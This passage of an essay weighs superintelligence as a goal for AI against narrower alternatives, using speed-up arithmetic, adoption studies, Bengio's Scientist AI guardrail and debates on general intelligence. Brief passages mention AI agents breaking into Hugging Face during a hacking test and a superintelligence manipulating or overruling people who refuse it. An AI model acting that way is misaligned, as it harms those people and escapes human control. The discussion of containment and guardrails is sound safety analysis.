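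The CRISPR example also supports a more cautious estimate. Researchers at the time had thousands of curiosities to choose from, and it is easier to see in hindsight that this one deserved attention. Regulators approved the first CRISPR-based treatment 11 years after scientists showed in 2012 how to use CRISPR to edit genes. A system that had the idea in 1990 would have started that process earlier but might not have shortened it.

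Amodei replies that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. In a simple trial, the number of patients needed falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works ten times as well needs about a hundredth as many patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he thinks they arguably should have taken about two. But because people age slowly, a trial of even a very effective treatment for ageing could still take decades unless researchers find an early sign that it works.

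He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of biological progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. This makes sense if experiments have a minimum duration, even though 1,000 years in ten is the same average rate. Suppose a line of research needs five successive six-month rounds of experiments. It will take two and a half years however clever the researchers are, so the first year produces no finished results. But a large enough system could pursue thousands of lines at once, and all of them would finish in the third year.

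In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a commenter objects that Amodei seems to assume AI will stay only slightly smarter than the smartest humans for those five to ten years. Amodei expects AI to help build better AI, but he thinks the effect will be smaller than people imagine because intelligence has diminishing marginal returns. If he is wrong, the tenfold estimate may be too low. A much smarter system would waste fewer experiments, but it would still have to wait for the results of those it ran.

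### The weak-link calculation

Economists call the steps that hold everything else up "weak links". Suppose a project takes ten years, and eight of those years go on work that AI can do a thousand times faster. The eight years shrink to about three days. The other two years don't change, so the project now takes just over two years, and

speed-up = 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/1,000) ≈ 5.

Making the AI a million times faster instead of a thousand would save less than three more days, while cutting the slow part from two years to one would save a year. The same formula gives the limit on how much a thousand copies of a system can speed up a project when some steps must happen in sequence.

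| Share of the time that AI can't shorten | Overall speed-up if the rest goes 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 20% | 5.0 |
| 10% | 9.9 |
| 1% | 91 |

The formula limits how long a single project takes, and biology is made up of many projects. Amodei's tenfold estimate would require AI to speed up at least 90% of the work if biology were one long project, but laboratories could also produce more by running more projects at once. If they ran a hundred times as many, science would produce far more each year even if each project still took two years. They would also need about a hundred times as much equipment and, for clinical trials, about a hundred times as many patients.

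### From code to software that people use

Software has few physical steps, but people still have to review code, decide what to publish and find users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

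| Stage of production | Output with all three kinds of tool, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, while releases rose by 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months has not. The data don't show whether this is because many of the extra apps are poor or because people haven't found them yet.

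Busy developers may be more likely to adopt new tools, which would make the effect of AI look larger than it is. To test this, Demirer and colleagues looked at two products without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits, and the other raised them by about 23%, so busy developers' adoption of new tools probably explains only a small part of the increase. The figure for releases may be too low because it includes none by agents working alone, which couldn't publish software themselves. The study couldn't directly measure whether each release was better than before, and it leaves out software that companies write for their own use.

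To explain the pattern, Demirer and colleagues use a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing. If the earlier stage produces *A* times as much and the human effort stays the same, the output of the later stage is multiplied by

(θ × *A*^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

θ measures how strongly the later stage depends on the earlier one, and σ measures how easily AI output can replace human effort. They estimate σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3. If θ is 0.8, for example, doubling the amount of code raises the later stage's output by 49%, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 71%.

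That is far below the fivefold gain in the ten-year project, because in this model people can't move the time they save to the slow part. A developer who used to spend 80% of her time writing code could spend all her time reviewing instead, and might then finish about five times as many projects. Demirer and colleagues accept that developers will reallocate their effort in practice, so some of the gap between code and releases may close. Better agents may also take over some of the reviewing.

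### Mathematics, where little stands in the way

Mathematical research doesn't depend on slow physical processes, and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. If capability alone brings results anywhere, it should do so in mathematics, and the announcements of autumn 2026 suggest that it does. Genewein and colleagues cite a batch of hundreds of AI-generated manuscripts, many with formal proofs, and a proof by OpenAI about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Rafizadeh presents the OpenAI result as addressing one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Genewein and colleagues describe it more narrowly, as a proof of "blowup" in finite time for the version of the equations with an outside force.

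Even here, some work remains for people. Suppose 200 manuscripts have no formal proof and each takes an expert two weeks to check. That adds up to about eight years of work for one person. Genewein and colleagues describe AI's refutations of another conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, only as "candidate" refutations. (The hypothesis concerns how quickly computers can solve certain logic problems.)

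A theorem may also change little outside mathematics. Aircraft designers already use approximate solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations and test their designs in wind tunnels, so a proof about extreme cases won't make flights cheaper. The mathematics shows that a system can make discoveries very quickly when it needs little from the physical world, but it is much weaker evidence of how quickly the system could develop a medicine.

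### The pace of adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that we should treat AI as "normal technology", meaning a powerful general-purpose technology like electricity. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) says that benefits and risks arrive when people deploy AI rather than when developers build it. Developers first invent a method and turn it into a product. People then have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. There is a limit to how fast each of these stages can happen.

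Factories, for example, were slow to adapt to electricity. Many owners at first replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor and left everything else as it was. The large gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

Narayanan and Kapoor give recent examples of slow adoption. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the obvious drawbacks. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon do better. According to the magazine Prospect, the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016.

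One reply is that these delays arise because people have to learn, agree or reorganise, and a system able to run laboratories and firms could do much of that itself. It could start a new company instead of persuading an old one to change. Amodei imagines AI as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and carries them out with robots or by directing people. By contrast, the original essay on normal technology, as quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), rejects "the notion of AI itself as an agent in determining its future". The two sides therefore disagree partly about whether AI will remain something people adopt.

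The ChatGPT example supports the reply better than it supports Narayanan and Kapoor. They report that use of the reasoning models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began switching reasoning on automatically. A better product removed much of the delay in adoption, and a superintelligence should be good at designing products. Air traffic control is a stronger example for them, because a new company can't direct its own planes through the same airspace.

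Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many limits lie, and should lie, outside the AI system, where it can't remove them by improving its own design. They admit that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to their essay, accepts that adoption can be slow, especially where safety is at stake, but argues that they understate how much AI could change human life. AI could be adopted slowly and still have enormous effects.

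A superintelligence could probably remove most delays caused by ignorance or bad management. It would have more trouble where someone has the right to refuse, such as a patient who won't join a trial or a town that doesn't want a reactor. It might get around those refusals by manipulating people or overruling them, but a developer that promised to keep people in control would break that promise by allowing it.

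### One event or a series of changes

*Lab vs. Life* compares Narayanan and Kapoor's account of AI as normal technology with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives as a single event, created in a laboratory in relative isolation from the rest of the world. In the normal technology account, developers learn from how people use each product, so progress in the laboratory depends partly on progress outside it, and the effects build up over decades.

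Genewein and colleagues also think a series of changes, as AI speeds up one field after another, may be more likely than a single transformative step. Some of these changes wouldn't require superintelligence. If recent trends lasted another ten years, effective compute would grow 10-billion-fold, enough in principle to run more than 8 billion copies of every AI system running today. Work that today's AI can do would become cheap and plentiful even if the best systems stopped improving.

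The Turing test is a precedent for passing a milestone quietly. For decades, people expected a turning point when a machine could pass the test by conversing as a human does. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that AI had passed the popular version of the test and daily life had kept going. It expects day-to-day life to keep feeling "surprisingly constant" because people's habits are slow to change.

A fast series of advances can be hard to distinguish from a single event. If AI became superhuman in one field after another over three weeks, a researcher might record dozens of separate steps, while legislators returning from their summer break would see only one change.

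It makes sense to ask for the date superintelligence arrives if its arrival is a single event, and the effects may soon confirm it. If it arrives through a series of events, saying "we have reached superintelligence" is more like saying "the Industrial Revolution has begun". Historians can choose a year and defend it, but nobody could have noticed the change on the day. Narayanan and Kapoor think we may not know whether somebody has built AGI even afterwards, partly because the concept is so imprecise.

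A published test would make it possible to date even a gradual change. A child grows continuously, but there is still a first day on which she is tall enough for the roller coaster. Passing the test wouldn't show that anything else about the system changed that day.

An AI's effects on the world can't establish whether it is superintelligent. A superintelligence with no access to laboratories might cure nobody for years, while billions of cheap copies of ordinary AI could transform an economy. Developers should therefore support a claim to have reached superintelligence with test results, and support any claim to have cured a disease separately, with evidence that patients have recovered.

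## Narrower goals proposed in its place

A developer that mainly wants to cure diseases could make that its goal instead of superintelligence. Several critics recommend narrower goals of this kind. Some want AI that learns new tasks quickly or works within one field, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants AI that understands the world but doesn't act in it. Others think the field shouldn't have a single goal.

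### Learning speed instead of general ability

In February 2026 Goldfeder and colleagues, including the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, proposed "superhuman adaptable intelligence". Such a system can learn to outdo people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. It doesn't have to be good at everything at once, so developers could build different systems for different tasks. They would measure success by how quickly a system acquires new skills.

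Goldfeder and colleagues argue that human intelligence isn't general. Evolution fitted people for tasks that mattered to survival, such as walking and recognising objects. These tasks feel easy to us but are very hard for machines, while chess feels hard and turned out to be fairly easy for computers. People can learn new skills only within a limited range, and they can't perceive its limits.

Goldfeder and colleagues require a definition of AI's goal to be feasible, consistent and assessable. They call several definitions of AGI inconsistent because they describe human abilities as "general". This objection is about wording, since a developer could rename the same target "human-level AI" and carry on as before. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that wording matters when it names a whole field's goal, because people who think humans are general may settle for imitating them.

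Their three criteria do not require a definition to settle which cases count, and their own definition is weak on this point. It covers tasks beyond human ability only if they have "utility", which the paper deliberately leaves undefined. "Speed" also needs a unit, because a system can learn quickly per hour but slowly per game. DeepMind's AlphaZero overtook a leading chess program after about four hours of playing against itself. No person could learn that fast, but AlphaZero needed millions of games, and few people play even 100,000 in a lifetime.

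A system's prior knowledge also affects how fast it seems to learn. A model trained on thousands of tax manuals may need no time to "learn" tax law. The researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence, which Goldfeder and colleagues say is the closest to theirs, adjusts for prior knowledge and experience. Their definition would need a similar adjustment.

The proposal resembles Sutskever's idea of a gifted fifteen-year-old who can learn any job, except that it encourages developers to build many specialists. In Machine Learning Times' *AGI Is Infeasible. Instead, Pursue Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, the consultant Eric Siegel welcomes the measure but doubts that a name containing both "superhuman" and "intelligence" will reduce hype. LeCun also has money at stake. The paper recommends world models, which predict the results of actions, and his company AMI Labs, which favours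 the same approach, has raised over $1 billion (Brown University, 2026). This financial interest doesn't make the goal a bad one, but the kind of audit Aguilera Briones proposes would record it.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that true generality is impossible, citing a "no free lunch" theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns methods of searching for a good option. Suppose there are finitely many options, each with a score from a finite list of possible scores. A method tries the options one at a time, never the same one twice, and can use the scores it has seen to choose the next. Let *f* be one way of assigning scores to all the options. For any two methods A and B, and any number of tries *m*,

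Σ P(scores seen | *f*, *m*, A) = Σ P(scores seen | *f*, *m*, B),

where each sum runs over every possible *f*. So if all possible problems count equally, no method finds good options faster than any other on average. Wolpert had published a similar result for learning in 1996. Averaged equally over all possible rules, no learning method is better than another at predicting cases it hasn't seen.

For example, suppose a light is either on or off each day, and we have to predict the third day after watching the first two. The method "same as yesterday" is right in four of the eight possible histories, and "opposite of yesterday" is right in the other four. Every other method is also right in four on average, because whatever the light did on the first two days, it could equally well be on or off on the third.

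Now suppose the light changes on only one day in ten. "Same as yesterday" is right 90% of the time and "opposite of yesterday" only 10%. The eight histories are no longer equally likely, so although the theorem is still true, we can't use it to choose a method.

Our world has many such regularities, but the theorem gives most of its weight to problems with almost none. Of all possible on-off histories of 100 days, fewer than one in 1,000 has a description more than 10 bits shorter than the history itself. The rest are close to random noise, which nobody could learn to predict. The Legg-Hutter score avoids the theorem by giving simpler environments more weight, so one agent, AIXI, can get the highest score.

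The theorem also gives no reason to prefer adaptable intelligence to general intelligence. No system learns faster than any other when learning speed is averaged equally over all possible rules, so the measure that Goldfeder and colleagues propose would be useless too. They avoid this by counting only useful tasks, but someone who wants to build AGI can do the same.

One can still defend the more modest claim that any finite system has to make assumptions about what it will encounter, and that assumptions tailored to one field can help there. Experiments are needed to determine how much they help.

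### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

In December 2025, LeCun said on a podcast that there was no such thing as general intelligence and called the concept "complete BS". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

LeCun, quoted in Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025), says people are general only across the problems they can imagine. There are far more possible problems than a brain could handle. Suppose a rule sorts patients into two groups by their answers to 60 yes-or-no questions. There are 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, possible sets of answers, and storing an arbitrary rule takes one bit for each. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections between neurons, so it couldn't store most of these rules even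 if each connection held several bits.

But nearly all of those rules are patternless lists that no doctor would want to learn. Hassabis made a similar distinction, saying that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but thought that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess, when evolution had prepared them for hunting and gathering.

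Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains don't have unlimited time or memory. Hassabis's standard does seem too easy to meet, because a home computer from 1985 could also run any learning program if it had unlimited memory and time. LeCun's standard is so strict that nothing could meet it. Treating generality as a matter of degree is more useful, and on that view people are much more general than pocket calculators and much less general than AIXI.

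Much of this argument was about a word, but the two also disagree about something experiments can settle. LeCun thinks that large language models are essentially a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, while Hassabis's company is investing heavily in them. The paper on adaptable intelligence repeats one of LeCun's reasons, that a language model's mistakes accumulate as it writes. If each piece of text has a chance *e* of introducing a fatal error, the chance that *n* pieces are all correct is

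(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

When *e* is 0.1%, the formula gives about 37% for 1,000 pieces and 0.005% for 10,000. It assumes that errors are independent and the model never corrects them. Ord made a similar assumption about AI agents and later gave it up. A model that can reread and test its work may end up with a correct long proof even if its first draft contains many errors.

### Systems for one field at a time

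In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) argues for Microsoft's bounded systems on safety grounds. He writes that nobody he has met has a reassuring explanation of how people could contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than they are. Because the system would never stop changing, they would have to keep succeeding forever. He expects systems focused on one domain to be easier to contain. According to a report carried by LexisNexis, he said such systems could be superhuman while posing "virtually no existential risk whatsoever".

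Fortune (2025) describes the term "humanist superintelligence" as an attempt to contrast Microsoft's goal with those of its competitors OpenAI and Meta. Suleyman warns that developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster.

His main example is medical diagnosis. Microsoft's system MAI-DxO solved 85% of a set of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors solved about 20%. The study behind these figures used 304 cases, in which the doctor or system had to ask questions and order tests before giving a diagnosis. The doctors worked without colleagues, books or web searches, so 20% is a poor guide to what a hospital could do.

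MAI-DxO is also less specialised than it sounds, because it is software that coordinates a general language model. OpenAI's o3 solved 78.6% of the cases without it. MAI-DxO has o3 play several roles, including a doctor who challenges the current diagnosis, and this raised the result to 85.5%. Most of the performance therefore came from the general model. The AI companion that Suleyman wants for everyone needs even broader knowledge.

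A narrow field doesn't guarantee safety either. In 2022 researchers at a small drug company took a program that normally searched for harmless medicines and made it search for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules likely to be highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX. The program couldn't plan or deceive anyone, so Suleyman is right that it would be easier to contain than a general agent, but people could still use it to do enormous harm.

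### An AI that predicts but doesn't act

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving up agency instead of breadth. It describes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. A world model produces theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions with probabilities. For example, if asked whether a drug will damage the liver, it might give a probability of 12% and explain why.

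*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) breaks agency down into intelligence, goals and the means to act, and proposes increasing intelligence while limiting the other two. Developers would train the system to explain observations rather than to earn rewards for what happens in the world, and would prevent it from carrying hidden plans from one question to the next. They could also ask it to make predictions for an imaginary world in which it doesn't exist. Otherwise, an election forecast, for instance, might be accurate only because publishing it changed how people voted.

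Bengio and colleagues argue that more computing power would make the system both more accurate and safer, because its training objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities, and more computing power would bring the system closer to it.

The proposed uses for a Scientist AI are helping human researchers, making it safer to build more intelligent AI, and acting as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acts, the guardrail estimates the probability that the action will cause serious harm, and blocks the action if that probability is above a set limit. The limit has to account for how many actions the agent takes. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 1% a day and about 97% over a year.

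In an interview with Bengio, Wiblin raised the objection that customers want agents. Bengio replied that guardrails would come first, and that his team would then use the same principles to design an agent. But an agent built on a predictor needs its own safety argument. Someone could write a short program that repeatedly queries the predictor for the action most likely to make money and then takes it.

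*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, 2026) accepts that guarantees about the predictor don't prevent anyone from using it in an agentic system. LawZero, Bengio's research organisation, adds that its safety case rests on assumptions and doesn't cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes.

The three proposals give up different capabilities.

| Proposal | General knowledge | Persistent operation | Scalable intelligence |
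|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman adaptable intelligence | Replaced by the ability to learn any useful task | Keeps learning; unattended work unspecified | Not required |
| Microsoft's humanist superintelligence | Mostly limited to one field | Limited autonomy | Kept within limits |
| Scientist AI | Kept | Given up | Kept |

Scientist AI therefore limits what the system does but not what it knows. To say when they had succeeded, its developers would still have to decide which questions it should answer, whose answers it should improve on, and by how much.

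### Whether anyone can test a system for everything

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres object to any goal without a stated scope. They argue in their abstract, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, that engineers can evaluate systems with specific applications by standard methods, but can't properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety. Their paper, which Jaiswal (2025) summarises in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, also traces the push for AGI to the eugenics movement, but the claim about testing doesn't depend on that history.

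A ladder's label, for example, gives its maximum load, so testers know how much weight to put on it and users know when to choose a stronger one. If the manufacturer said only that the ladder was good for everything, nobody would know which tests it had to pass.

One reply is that examiners can test a general system for each use separately. A driving examiner doesn't need a list of everything else a candidate can do. A hospital could likewise test a model on reading X-rays, approve it for that use and forbid others. This seems a good way to find out whether the system is useful.

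Testing a system for a specific job works less well for safety, because the system can do harm outside that job. The agents that broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be taking a hacking test. Passing an X-ray test shows that a model can read X-rays, but not that it will do nothing else. Gebru and Torres's objection is therefore strongest against systems that can act widely on their own. Limiting a system's access may help as much as limiting its knowledge.

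In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue more broadly that the term "AGI" makes people think they agree on a goal when they don't, makes claims about AI harder to refute, and hides political and ethical choices behind technical language. Talking about "general" systems also lets researchers postpone deciding what a system is for, which the paper calls "generality debt". The paper adds that money and luck, more than merit, can decide which goals researchers adopt, and that a few companies with enormous computing resources set the goal for everyone else.

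The paper recommends pursuing many specific goals, chosen with help from other disciplines and from the people AI affects. It acknowledges that a better definition of AGI might solve these problems. But people usually want AGI as a goal because it would unify the field, which conflicts with having many goals. The term also carries so much cultural weight that a careful definition might not reduce the hype.

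For researchers who still want one overarching goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That is a better motive than outperforming people on exams, but it is even less well defined than superintelligence, because people disagree about what benefits them. It can be tested only after someone turns it into specific goals, such as reducing the number of missed cancers.

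### In defence of vague goals

Researchers often start with a vague aim and make it precise as they learn more. The botanist Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word "gene" in 1909, when nobody knew what a gene was made of. If biologists had waited for an exact definition, they might never have done the experiments that led to one. Definitions of AGI have also become more exact. Genewein and colleagues' comparison with tens of thousands of experts is more precise than Bostrom's "greatly exceeds".

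Aguilera Briones gives a reason to doubt that this will continue until everyone agrees. In 2023 a research team claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early version of GPT-4. People largely agreed about what the model could do but still disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. More evidence about AI can't settle how much poetry should count compared with chemistry, whereas experiments did much to settle what a gene was made of.

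A field can also make progress without an end point, as aircraft engineers do when they improve safety, though comparing AI systems this way requires deciding how much each task counts. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against placing AI on a single scale of intelligence because its abilities are so uneven. Researchers can still agree that a system is better if it improves at some tasks and gets worse at none. A vague goal therefore does little harm to research as long as researchers choose precise problems.

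### General systems against specialists

Another defence of general AI is that it works. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) that methods that can use ever more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge of a subject. Goldfeder and colleagues agree, but say this is a reason to use general *methods*, not to build a single general *system*. DeepMind used the same method, AlphaZero, for chess, Go and shogi, but trained a separate network for each game.

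Several recent results do favour general systems. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, OpenAI entered a model that had extra training in programming and used strategies people had designed for the contest. It scored 213 points, around the middle of the field. OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer general model that did not use those strategies. Under the same submission limit, o3 scored about 396, enough for a gold medal.

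Two specialised DeepMind systems together scored 28 out of 42 on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. People had to translate the problems into a formal language for them, and some solutions took up to three days. In 2025 an advanced version of Google's Gemini model read that year's problems in English and scored 35 within the normal time of four and a half hours.

Neither comparison is entirely fair. The general models were newer, and the mathematics problems were different. DeepMind had also given Gemini extra training on mathematical problems and solutions, so it was partly a specialist.

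Specialized systems can still be much cheaper than general ones. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles that people find fairly easy. Aguilera Briones notes that the best entry in its 2025 competition solved 24% of the private puzzles. In February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on a comparable set, about 3.5 times as high, but each attempt cost more than 50 times as much.

Outside text and code, specialized AI systems have often stayed ahead of general ones. OpenAI's o3 won an online chess tournament between general chatbots in August 2025. Magnus Carlsen, who was commentating, put its rating at about 1,200, the level of a casual club player. The best chess programs are rated around 3,600. Newer chatbots may well play better, but they would have to close a gap of about 2,400 points.

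Weather forecasting suggests a middle way between general and single-task systems. Microsoft researchers trained their model Aurora on more than a million hours of varied weather and climate data, then adapted it to tasks such as predicting air quality, ocean waves and cyclone paths. They reported in *Nature* in 2025 that it beat existing operational forecasts on all of these. Broad training helped, but it covered only one area of science, and each task still needed its own adaptation.

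A general system can also use specialist systems as tools. A chatbot that plays chess badly can run a chess program, copy its moves and beat Carlsen. It counts as superhuman at chess only if the rules of the test let it use the program.
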